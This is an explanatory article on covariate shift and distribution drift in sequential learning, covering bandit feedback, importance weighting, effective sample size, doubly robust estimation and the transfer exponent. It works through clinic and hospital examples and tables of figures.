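# Covariate shift and distribution drift in sequential learning: when early data helps and when it misleads

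## A learner, a stream of data and a change in the inputs

Covariate shift is a change in the kind of inputs a learning system receives while the outcome to expect for any given input stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Distribution drift is broader and covers any change over time in the process that generates the data. Both matter in sequential learning, where data arrive one item at a time and the learner has to predict or act along the way. Spam filters, online shops' recommendation systems and hospital risk models all work this way. They learn from data collected under one set of conditions and then apply what they learned under another, where it may help, make no difference or do harm.

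For example, a clinic might have two treatments, A and B, for the same condition. Patients arrive one by one. The clinic records each patient's age, blood pressure and medical history (the input, x), picks a treatment, and some weeks later sees how well it worked (the outcome, y, a score between 0 and 1). At first about one patient in five is over 75. Then a nursing home opens nearby and the share rises to three in five. P is the distribution that generates the data before the change, Q is the distribution after it, and n_P and n_Q are the numbers of patients from each.

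Rigollet and Zeevi (2010), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates*, trace this family of problems to the allocation of treatments in clinical trials. Suk and Kpotufe (2020), in *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts*, add a change of population, such as when researchers extend a trial to a new group of patients. Such changes are easy to find in hospital records. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, examined 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and found shifts linked to age, admission from nursing homes and type of hospital, but none linked to sex.

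### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x): how common each kind of patient is, and what happens to a patient of that kind. Under covariate shift only the factor for the inputs moves:

Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x).

The nursing home is an example of this. An 80-year-old on treatment A does as well as 80-year-olds on A always did, but there are now more of them. Medical statisticians call this case-mix shift. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual causes, including an aging population, a new facility that brings in different patients, and moving a model from one site to another.

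Label shift splits the distribution the other way round. The outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome goes with the same inputs as before:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y).

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia predictor trained in August on chest X-rays from a population in which 0.1 percent have the disease. In January it flags 5 percent of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but it is more common in January. This raises the probability that a patient with a given symptom has pneumonia. Suppose 80 percent of patients with pneumonia cough, as do 10 percent of other patients. A coughing patient then has about a 0.8 percent chance of having pneumonia if 0.1 percent of patients have it, and about a 30 percent chance if 5 percent do.

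Concept drift is a change in the outcome to expect for a given input:

Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x).

The inputs may stay the same while the label or outcome that goes with them changes. A survey of medical imaging, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labeled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. At the clinic with two treatments, the equivalent would be a bacterium becoming resistant to A, so that the same kind of patient now does worse on it.

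By this definition, label shift usually involves concept drift, as the coughing patients show. Authors use the term differently, though. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses it for any change in the joint distribution. Other authors call a change in the relation "real" drift and a change in the inputs "virtual" drift. Here, concept drift always means a change in the relation.

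A common rule for choosing between covariate shift and label shift is based on cause and effect. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption where the inputs cause the outcome, and Lipton and colleagues favor label shift where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues doubt that the rule is very useful, since in many real tasks some inputs are causes of the outcome, some are effects of it, and some merely share a cause with it.

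The pneumonia predictor is still right about each X-ray if January brought covariate shift, but it underestimates the probability of pneumonia if January brought label shift, because it learned from a population where pneumonia was rare. New X-rays without diagnoses cannot rule out covariate shift, because covariate shift allows any change in the inputs. Telling the two apart requires either an assumption or collecting diagnoses for the new X-rays.

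### Sudden change and gradual drift

A distribution can also change at different speeds. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) writes the distribution at time t as a mixture,

P_t = (1 − s(t)) · P + s(t) · Q,

where s(t) goes from 0 to 1. In a sudden change s jumps at a single moment, the change point: the nursing home opens on a Monday with every bed full. In gradual drift s climbs over weeks or months, and patients from the old and the new population arrive interleaved while the beds fill. There is also incremental drift, in which the distribution itself slides along a path, as when a neighborhood ages by a few months every year. After a sudden change one date separates old data from new. During incremental drift no such date exists, and every past patient is slightly out of date, the earliest ones most.

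Webb and colleagues define the magnitude of a drift as the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its path length as the total distance the distribution moves in between. If a clinic sees many flu patients every winter and few after spring, the drift in its patient mix over a full year has a magnitude near zero but a long path length. A learner that compared only one January with the next would miss this seasonal change.

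### What the learner sees and how to score it

A learner with full information finds out, after each round, how every option would have turned out. An investor, for example, can also see the prices of the shares she did not buy. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives medical treatment as the classic example, because nobody observes how a patient given treatment A would have done on treatment B. A contextual bandit is a learner that sees an input, picks one of several actions (called "arms") and observes only that action's reward.

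One public dataset covers 5,528 patients taking warfarin, a widely used blood thinner. It records 93 characteristics of each patient and the dose physicians settled on after some weeks of adjustment. *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) turns this data into a bandit problem in which the learner chooses a low, medium or high dose. Because the dataset includes the right dose, a researcher can score any choice the learner makes, whereas a clinic treating live patients sees only the result of the dose it gave.

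Limited feedback changes which strategies work, even without drift. Suppose A cures 60 percent of patients and B 50 percent, and the clinic always gives whichever treatment has the better average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the first patient on A fails to recover and the first on B recovers. A's average is then zero and B's stays above zero, so the clinic never tries A again and cures, on average, one fewer patient in every ten. With full information, both averages would keep updating, which would correct the error. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) reports that the total loss from following the best average stays bounded under full information but grows in proportion to time under bandit feedback. Methods that keep exploring hold the loss under bandit feedback to logarithmic growth.

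That total loss is the regret. Write f^i(x) for the expected outcome of treatment i for patient x. Suk and Kpotufe count regret only over the rounds after the change:

regret = sum over t = n_P + 1, …, n of [ max_i f^i(x_t) − f^(chosen)(x_t) ],

where n is the total number of patients so far. If B cures 70 percent of older patients and A cures 50 percent, each older patient who gets A adds 0.2 to the regret, whether or not that particular patient happens to recover. The learner has been running since the first patient, so its decisions under P affect the sum even though P's own losses are not in it.

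For a learner that only predicts, the matching quantity is the excess error, which is the learner's error under Q minus that of the best possible predictor under Q. The subtraction removes the error due to chance, which no amount of data could eliminate. If the best possible predictor is wrong about 10 percent of the new patients and the clinic's model about 14 percent, the excess error is 4 percentage points.

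### Too few patients or too wide a group

To estimate how well A works for a 70-year-old, the clinic has to average over patients who resemble her, since it has seen few or none exactly like her. If the group is narrow, it contains so few patients that chance dominates the average, but widening it brings in people for whom A works differently. Variance, or noise, is the error from chance, and bias is the error from mixing unlike cases.

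The usual method cuts the space of inputs into bins of side length r and averages within each. The analysis needs an assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes, and the standard one is the Lipschitz condition: the expected outcome changes by at most λ · r over a distance r. With m patients in a bin, the error of the average is then roughly

1/√m + λ · r.

Suppose age is the only input, 1,000 patients are spread evenly between ages 18 and 98, and λ = 1 when that age range is scaled to length 1.

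| Bin width r | Years of age | Patients in bin | Noise, 1/√m | Bias, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The middle row balances the two errors. If N patients spread evenly over d independent characteristics, a bin of width r holds about N · r^d of them. Setting 1/√(N · r^d) equal to r gives r = N^(−1/(2+d)), and the error shrinks at the same rate. Adding characteristics quickly makes the problem harder. With the same 1,000 patients and four characteristics, the best width is about 0.32, each bin holds only 10 patients, and both errors are about three times as large as with age alone.

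Rigollet and Zeevi treat a more general case, in which the expected outcome changes by at most a constant times r^β. The exponent β, called the smoothness, is 1 in the Lipschitz case and smaller for rougher relations. Up to a logarithmic factor, the formula for the width stays the same except that 2β + d replaces 2 + d. Their policy treats each bin as a separate small bandit problem.

The best bin width depends on how many patients fall in each bin, and so on the distribution of the inputs. Where patients are scarce, an 8-year bin holds fewer of them and the best bin is wider. A change in the mix of patients therefore changes how much averaging is best, even if the treatments work as well as before.

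### Not knowing that anything has happened

In the textbook version of covariate shift, the learner trains on one batch of data and is then used on another. Each observation's batch is known, so the learner can compare the two batches and use importance weighting, which weights each old patient by how much more common such patients are under Q than under P. Elayan and colleagues do this by fitting a model to predict whether a patient came before or after a given date, so their method requires knowing that date.

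A sequential learner usually doesn't know when its inputs change. As Suk and Kpotufe point out, people running an ongoing clinical study are unlikely to know in advance when the population will change. The clinic cannot tell which of its records came from before the change.

Detecting the change takes time. Five patients from the new mix will typically include three over 75, but five from the old mix will include three or more about 6 percent of the time. If the clinic checked patients in blocks of five and raised an alarm whenever a block had at least three over 75, it would have a false alarm about once every 86 patients. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the clinic then spends longer treating new patients on old assumptions.

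Drift detectors are hard to evaluate on real data because the true date of a change is usually unknown. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, therefore shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift and then inserted a change at a random point. Most of the 14 detectors did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones. One test produced covariate shift by dropping every observation above the median of one input variable, which changes the inputs but not their relation to the outcome. For sudden changes of this kind, the detector that looked only at inputs had an average rank of 12.7 out of 14, while the best detectors, which tracked the model's errors, had average ranks between 3 and 5. Tracking errors requires outcomes, however, and hospitals often get those late, so Subasri and colleagues used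 a method that doesn't need them. It found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but in 14-day windows it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

A learner that cannot tell when the inputs changed keeps using its old data, which can mislead it in three ways. First, the old data can distort the fitted model, so the clinic's estimates are best for the working-age patients it used to see and worst for the older patients it now treats. Second, the old data can distort tuning choices such as the bin width, which the clinic chose for the old mix of patients and which may average too much or too little for the new mix. Third, a neural network learns by making many small adjustments to its internal weights, and training on old data can leave those weights in a state where the network learns the new data less well than a fresh network would.

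## Why accuracy falls when only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, every old record is still correct, but a model fitted to those records can predict badly for the new patients. The risk depends largely on whether the model is flexible enough to express the true relation between inputs and outcomes. A model that is too simple trades errors on some patients for errors on others, and the mix of patients in the training data determines whose errors count most.

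### One number for everyone

Suppose the clinic wants to predict whether a patient will need hospital care within a year (1 if so, 0 if not). Patients come in two types, A and B (these are not treatments). Type A patients never need hospital care and type B patients always do. Under P, 90 percent of patients are type A. Under Q, 90 percent are type B.

The crudest possible model predicts the same number c for every patient. Its average squared error under P is

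0.9 · c² + 0.1 · (1 − c)²,

which is smallest at c = 0.1. Under Q the two shares trade places, and the best value is c = 0.9, with an error of 0.09. The model with c = 0.1 has an error of 0.73 under Q, so its excess error is 0.64, which is (0.9 − 0.1)².

Adding more old patients doesn't help, because it only brings c closer to 0.1. Adding new patients helps, but slowly. With 1,000 old patients and 100 new ones, 190 of the 1,100 are type B, so c is about 0.17 and the excess error is still 0.53. The clinic would need 15,000 new patients to bring the pooled average up to 0.85. If it threw away the old records and averaged only the 100 new outcomes, its expected excess error would be 0.0009. Even using a single new patient's outcome would give an expected excess error of 0.09, much lower than the 0.53 from pooling all 1,100.

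Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. If the true outcome is x² and the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. For new inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best slope is 3. At x = 2, the old line predicts about 1.8, but the true value is 4.

Now give the model two numbers, one per type. It learns 0 for type A and 1 for type B from either population, and its excess error is zero. To make the example less tidy, suppose each outcome also varies by chance with variance σ². The model then has some noise, because it averages a limited number of patients of each type. With 900 old patients of type A and 100 of type B, its expected excess error under Q is

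0.1 · σ²/900 + 0.9 · σ²/100 ≈ 0.009σ².

The second term dominates because type B is scarce in the old data and common among the new patients. The two-number model's error shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, whereas the one-number model's error stays near 0.64. Although the 1,000 old records harm the one-number model, adding them to the records of 100 new patients cuts the two-number model's error from 0.02σ² to about 0.005σ².

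### Weighting the old patients

Importance weighting corrects the one-number model using the old data and the new patients' types, which the clinic sees on arrival, so the clinic doesn't have to wait a year for their outcomes. It multiplies each old patient's error by the density ratio, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), before fitting. For type A the ratio is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and for type B it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The 900 old patients of type A then have a total weight of 100, and the 100 of type B have a total weight of 900. The weighted average outcome is 900/1,000 = 0.9, the best value under Q.

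Weighting by the density ratio works because it turns an average over P into an average over Q. An input that is nine times as common under Q as under P counts nine times as much. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the density ratio gives the best weights when the model is misspecified and the sample is very large. If the model is correct, equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best weights lie in between.

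Weighting has a cost because the fit now depends mostly on a few patients. Here 100 people supply 90 percent of the total weight. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of new observations that the weighted old ones are worth. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it by comparing two variances. The weighted average of the outcomes y, with I as its true value, has a variance of roughly

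Σ w² (y − I)² / (Σ w)².

If the squared deviations (y − I)² are unrelated to the weights, this simplifies to Var(y) · Σ w² / (Σ w)². The plain average of m new patients has variance Var(y)/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example this is 1,000² / (900 · 1/81 + 100 · 81), or about 123, so the 1,000 old patients count as about 123 new ones.

The formula is a rule of thumb, and its accuracy depends on the assumption about the deviations. The figure of 123 is exactly right for a blood test whose average and spread are the same in both types, but it is too low for the outcomes in the example. There, the patients with a weight of 9 are 0.1 away from the average of 0.9, while those who are 0.9 away have a weight of 1/9. Putting these numbers into the first expression gives the same variance as 1,000 new patients would.

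The effective sample size can fall quickly as P and Q move apart. If an input follows a normal distribution under P and its mean shifts by one standard deviation, 1,000 old observations are equivalent to about 370 new ones. A shift of two standard deviations leaves about 18, and a shift of three leaves less than one. The variance can be infinite, as *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) notes. This happens, for example, if a normally distributed input keeps its mean but its variance at least doubles.

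A common compromise is to flatten the weights. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) describes Shimodaira's version, which raises the density ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. For the 1,000 old patients this gives:

| λ | Weight of type A | Weight of type B | Fitted number | Excess error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1,000 |
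| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 360 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 176 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 123 |

Full weighting is best with a thousand patients because the noise is small, but a smaller λ could work better with only twenty patients whose outcomes vary a lot by chance.

### When weighting is unnecessary

If the model can express the truth, weighting brings no gain and may do harm. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. They applied it to old data only, counting every observation once. Its excess error under Q is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

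Tr(I_Q · I_P⁻¹) / n_P.

I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices under the two distributions, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the model's parameters. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the two-number model, the trace is 0.1/0.9 + 0.9/0.1 ≈ 9.1, compared with 2 without a shift, so the 1,000 old patients are worth about 220 new ones.

Ge and colleagues also proved that, once there are enough data, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Their result holds without any limit on the density ratio, but the minimum sample size can grow quickly with the shift. In their linear regression example with k inputs, the minimum rises from roughly k to k³ as the average input moves away from the training average.

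Weighting makes no difference in the two-number model, since all patients of one type have the same weight, but it does affect the fit of a straight line. Suppose y = βx plus noise, where x has a standard deviation of 1 and its average moves from 0 under P to 2 under Q. The trace is 5 for the ordinary fit and, by Shimodaira's formula for large samples, about 186 for the weighted fit. The weighted fit therefore needs about 37 times as much data for the same accuracy, because it relies mainly on the few old patients with large x, while the ordinary fit uses all of them to estimate β.

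Ge and colleagues found cases with misspecified models where the ordinary fit converges to the wrong answer and the weighted fit converges to the right one. Their guarantee for weighting requires a bounded density ratio, and they proved that weighting is optimal only for some specially constructed problems.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether real models are close to correct. Ge and colleagues argue that very large models are, because they can express almost any relation. *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that with limited data, modelers have to restrict a model to keep it from fitting noise, which makes it misspecified. The second argument seems stronger for a clinic with a thousand records. Ge and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the unweighted fit can be suboptimal under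 covariate shift for kernel methods, a flexible family of models.

### Inputs that the old data never covered

Suppose 20 percent of the new patients belong to a third type, C, that is absent from the old data. The density ratio for type C is 0.2 divided by zero, and there are no old type C patients to weight. Any weighted average of the old outcomes still covers only types A and B. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore assumes that every input possible under Q is also possible under P. Coverage can also be partial, and the transfer exponent measures how thin it is.

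Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested models on inputs their training data did not cover. In one case they trained models on simulated buildings with glazing of up to 25 percent, then had them predict the heating load at 40 percent. The true average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square meter. Two methods based on decision trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25 percent, because a tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split. A group of neural networks continued the trend and reached 24.5. A Gaussian process, which falls back on a default value far from its data, predicted 21.9. The predictions depended on each model's design because the training data had no examples at 40 percent.

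Another method builds prediction intervals from a model's errors on held-out old data, weighted by estimated density ratios. It abstains if the weighted data cannot support an interval. In tests where the new inputs overlapped with the old ones, the effective sample size of the held-out data largely predicted how often the method abstained. It abstained on at most 1 percent of new cases on the four datasets where that size was above 120, but on 54 percent where it was 12 and 76 percent where it was 7. Exact density ratios did not help, as the method abstained on 28 percent of cases with them and 26 percent with estimated ones.

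The effective sample size can be large even when the old data do not cover the new inputs. In a test on concrete strength, it was 38 when old and new specimens overlapped in age, but 60 when every new specimen was older than every old one. The formula uses only the weights of old observations, so the result does not reflect regions that have none.

### When the weights are estimates

In practice the clinic doesn't know the density ratio. It can estimate the ratio by comparing the inputs of old and new patients, but errors in the estimate carry over to the model. Zhang and colleagues show that the weighted model's excess error is at most twice the average absolute error of the weights over the old data, plus a term that shrinks as the labeled data grow. Suppose the clinic believes that 80 percent of new patients are type B, when 90 percent are. Its weights are 2/9 and 8 instead of 1/9 and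 9, an average error of 0.2, so the first part of the bound is 0.4. The actual excess error is much smaller, 0.01, because the model predicts 0.8 instead of 0.9.

Estimation is hardest where the ratio is large. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q has density −log x, so the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. By the formula, old observations are still equivalent to half as many new ones, so weighting is feasible if the ratio can be estimated.

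Liu and colleagues first estimate a relative density ratio, which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q. With an equal mixture, this ratio cannot exceed 2. In the A/B example it is 0.2 for type A and 1.8 for type B, and a simple formula converts these to the weights 1/9 and 9. The conversion magnifies errors near the upper limit, so an estimate of 1.9 instead of 1.8 would give a weight of 19 instead of 9. They therefore cap the estimate before converting it. They prove that the final predictor's accuracy is near-optimal over a range of smoothness levels, provided that the number of unlabeled inputs grows fast enough relative to the number of labeled ones.

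Another approach is to make the result less sensitive to the weights. A doubly robust estimator combines estimated weights with a preliminary model of the outcome. In the one-number case it averages the preliminary model's predictions over the new patients, then adds the weighted average of that model's errors on the old patients. Suppose the preliminary model predicts 0.1 for type A and 0.8 for type B, and the clinic uses the wrong weights of 2/9 and 8:

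- Predictions averaged over the new patients: 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.73
- Correction from the old patients: 0.9 · (2/9) · (0 − 0.1) + 0.1 · 8 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.14
- Sum: 0.87

The right answer is 0.9. The preliminary model alone is off by 0.17 and the weights alone by 0.10, but the combination is off by only 0.03. This remaining error comes from products of the model's errors and the weights' errors, so it would vanish if either were exact.

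Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, proved the first finite-sample guarantees of this kind. Their bound on the excess error contains the product of the errors in the two preliminary estimates, plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the complexity of the model. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, their product shrinks like n^(−1/2). Weighting alone typically needs a density ratio estimate whose own error shrinks like n^(−1/2). For models with a fixed number of parameters, they showed that the excess error shrinks like 1/n however poor the two preliminary estimates are, as long as the estimates stay bounded.

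The bound for fixed-parameter models grows with the square of the largest estimated weight, so it is weak when the shift is large. Lee and Ma also assume that the final model can express the true relation, so their guarantees don't cover models like the one-number model, which need weighting most. For many of the models those guarantees do cover, Ge and colleagues had already shown that the ordinary fit is near-optimal.

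### Inputs that keep shifting

If the inputs change continually, the density ratio changes with them. Zhang and colleagues consider a learner that starts with a batch of labeled data and then receives a few unlabeled inputs per round. Estimating the ratio from the latest round alone is very noisy. If 90 percent of patients are now type B and a round contains five patients, the estimated share of type B will be 60 percent or lower about one time in twelve. Using all past rounds reduces the noise but mixes in patients from distributions that no longer apply.

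The Accous algorithm runs estimators side by side on stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. Each estimates a density ratio by fitting a logistic regression that distinguishes the initial inputs from the recent ones. A second procedure combines the estimates, giving more influence to estimators that have performed well recently. The algorithm then refits the predictor on the original labeled data, using the latest combined estimates as weights. Since the stretches double in length, only about log t estimators are active in round t.

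Over T rounds, the average excess error is at most of order

1/√N₀ + max{(V/T)^(1/3), 1/√T},

where N₀ is the number of labeled observations and V is the total distance that the input distribution travels, its path length. V/T is the average change per round. Reducing that change by a factor of eight halves the corresponding term. The learner doesn't need to know V in advance.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with five unlabeled inputs per round. On a dataset that combines images of handwritten digits and house numbers, the error rates in percent were:

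| How the inputs change | No adaptation | Weights from all past rounds | Accous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, in one direction | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Abrupt switches at regular intervals | 11.3 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Smooth cycles | 10.0 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| Abrupt switches at random times | 11.3 | 13.4 | 10.3 |

Weights based on all past rounds did worse than no adaptation in the three faster patterns of change. They helped under slow change, and on a breast cancer dataset they beat Accous, with an error of 3.6 percent compared with 4.6 percent for Accous.

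The same thing happened on real data, American high school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013. The researchers used those from before 1945 as labeled data and fed in the later ones in order, ten per round. Weights from all past rounds worked well at first, but their errors became large after about 400 rounds. Accous did better than every other method they tried.

All the labels in this setting come from the first batch. Zhang and colleagues assume that the density ratio relative to that batch stays bounded, so the inputs never move to where the first batch has no data. If the inputs keep moving away from the first batch, fewer of its records resemble the current ones, and its effective sample size falls. Collecting new labels can make up for this loss in a way that better weights cannot.

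## How much old data is worth after the shift

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, worked out how much old data is worth relative to new data for classification with two labels. They assume covariate shift and a smooth relation between inputs and labels, but no particular formula for that relation. A fitted straight line can carry information from 50-year-olds to 90-year-olds, but a learner that assumes only smoothness needs data close to every new input. The value of old data to such a learner therefore depends on how many old patients resemble each new one.

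### The transfer exponent

Write B(x, r) for the ball of radius r around x, meaning all inputs within distance r of it, and scale the inputs so that the largest possible distance is 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(B(x, r))

for every radius r and (apart from a set of probability zero) every input x that can occur under Q. In words, P must give each ball at least a constant times r^γ of the probability that Q gives it. If γ = 0, P covers small balls as well as large ones, up to a constant. If γ is positive, P may get thinner as the balls shrink, and γ limits how quickly.

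For example, suppose the clinic's patients are between 20 and 100 years old. New patients' ages are spread evenly over this range, while the density of earlier patients fell linearly with age to zero at 100.

| Ages | Width r | Share of old patients | Share of new patients | Old share / new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 to 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 99.2 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 |

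The last column equals r, so γ = 1. Among 10,000 old patients, about 100 are over 92 and one is over 99.2.

In a version of one of Kpotufe and Martinet's examples, Q is uniform between −1 and 1 and P has a density proportional to |x|^γ. The density ratio grows without limit near zero, but the transfer exponent is γ. If the density of P instead vanishes faster than any power of |x| near zero, as exp(−1/|x|) does, the exponent is infinite.

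If the density ratio is bounded, γ is 0. In the earlier example with patient types A and B, no type was more than nine times as common under Q as under P, so any group's probability under P is at least a ninth of its probability under Q. If Q has inputs in a region where P has none, like the patients of type C, γ is infinite.

The exponent also covers cases where the new inputs occupy only a thin slice of the old input region. Let P be uniform on a square and Q uniform on a line through it. A small ball of radius r centered on the line has probability proportional to r² under P and to r under Q, so γ = 1. In general, γ = d_P − d, where the old inputs vary in d_P directions and the new ones in d.

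Swapping P and Q changes γ. If the old data lie on the line and the new inputs fill the square, γ is infinite because almost every new input has no old data around it. In the age example, the reverse shift has γ = 0 because a clinic that has seen patients of all ages evenly has plenty of records for any other mix of ages.

### What other distances miss

Total variation, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this asymmetry. It can also be large when old data work well. It is 0.8 out of a possible 1 for types A and B, although the two-number model learned both types from old records alone. It is 1 for the line in the square, because Q puts all its probability on the line and P puts none there.

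Many older guarantees bound the error under Q by a term that shrinks with the data plus a multiple of such a distance, which stays the same however many old records there are. Kpotufe and Martinet show that old data alone can bring the excess error to zero whenever γ is finite.

Refined versions of total variation compare only those sets that a given family of classifiers could separate. With linear classifiers, they are still at least 1/2 for the line in the square. Their advantage is that they take the model into account. Kpotufe and Martinet concede that γ describes what the best possible method can do and doesn't capture how a shift affects a particular family of models.

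The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over Q. In the age example it is modest, about 0.31, but the ratio has no upper limit, so guarantees that require a bounded ratio don't apply. For the line in the square there is no density ratio, so the KL divergence doesn't exist and importance weighting fails.

### The exchange rate

The exchange rate follows from the same balance between noise and bias that sets the best bin width. If the new inputs are spread evenly over d dimensions, a bin of width r holds about n_Q · r^d new observations, but possibly only n_P · r^(d+γ) old ones. The best width is therefore:

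- with new data only, r = n_Q^(−1/(2β+d))
- with old data only, r = n_P^(−1/(2β+d+γ))

The two datasets are equally useful when these widths are equal, which happens when

n_Q = n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d+γ)).

Kpotufe and Martinet proved that, up to constant factors, this is the best possible exchange rate when Q is nearly uniform, and they also covered the general case. In both cases the minimax rate for the excess error is

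(n_P^(d₀/(d₀+γ/β)) + n_Q)^(−(α+1)/d₀).

Here d₀ = 2 + d/β if Q is nearly uniform on the region it occupies, and d₀ = 2 + α + d/β if Q can have any shape. The expression in the large parentheses is an effective sample size, which converts the old data into an equivalent amount of new data and adds it to n_Q.

The margin exponent α appears because a classifier loses accuracy only where its estimated probability falls on the wrong side of one half. If its estimates are all within t of the truth, this can happen only on inputs whose true probability is within t of one half. By the definition of α, these make up at most a constant times t^α of the new inputs, and a mistake on any of them raises the chance of error there by at most 2t. The excess error is therefore at most of order t^(α+1).

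A simple method achieves this rate by finding the k records closest to the new input, whether old or new, and predicting their majority label. It needs no importance weights, but the best k is of order N^(2/d₀), where N is the effective sample size, so choosing it requires knowing γ, α, β and d.

Take α = β = d = 1 and let Q have any shape, so that d₀ = 4. Then n_P old observations are worth n_P^(4/(4+γ)) new ones, and the excess error is of order one over the square root of the effective sample size. For 10,000 old records and no new ones:

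| γ | Worth in new records | Excess error, order of | New records needed to halve the error | Extra old records needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1,585 | 0.025 | 4,800 | 47,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.10 | 300 | 150,000 |

At γ = 4, a million old records would be worth only 1,000 new ones. These figures ignore constant factors, and when β = d = 1 the guarantee for the nearest-neighbor method has an additional logarithmic factor.

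The constants can matter a lot. At γ = 0, an old record can still be worth much less than a new one. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, studied the prediction of numerical outcomes and found that if the density ratio is at most b, the effective sample size is

n_P/b + n_Q.

With b = 9, as for types A and B, 1,000 old records are worth at least about 111 new ones, close to the 123 from the formula for weighted averages. With b = 1,000, they might be worth only one new record, although γ is 0 in both cases.

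Old data are worth more relative to new data in higher dimensions. With γ = 4, raising d from 1 to 5 gives d₀ = 8, and 10,000 old records are worth about 464 new ones instead of 100. The error is still higher, at about 0.22 instead of 0.10, because new data are also less informative in five dimensions.

### Why no method can do better

Kpotufe and Martinet prove that the rate is the best possible by constructing a set of problems that are hard for every method. They divide the input space into small cells of width r. In some of the cells, Q puts its probability in a small central block, and P puts only r^γ times as much there. P puts the rest of its probability for the cell near the edge, where Q has none. The two distributions look alike at scales larger than r, but within these cells P has little probability where the new inputs fall.

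In each of these central blocks, the probability of label 1 is slightly above or slightly below one half, by an amount proportional to r^β. Elsewhere both labels are equally likely, so all classifiers are equally accurate there. The learner therefore has to work out whether the probability is above or below one half in each central block.

This takes many labels. If the probability is either 0.55 or 0.45, the majority of ten labels is wrong about 38 percent of the time, counting half of the ties as wrong. In general, the learner needs on the order of 1/r^(2β) labels in the block. A block receives about n_Q · r^d new records and n_P · r^(d+γ) old ones. Kpotufe and Martinet choose r so that these records are just too few. They then use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to show that any method gets a constant fraction of the blocks wrong. Adding up the losses gives the rate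 above.

The learner in this proof knows both input distributions exactly, so only more labels, not more unlabeled inputs or better estimates of the density ratio, can improve the rate.

### When new labels are worth buying

New labels start to lower the error noticeably once their number is comparable to the effective sample size of the old data. In the table's example with γ = 1, adding 100 labels would raise the effective sample size from 1,585 to 1,685 and lower the error by only 3 percent. At γ = 4, the same 100 labels would double the effective sample size and lower the error by 29 percent.

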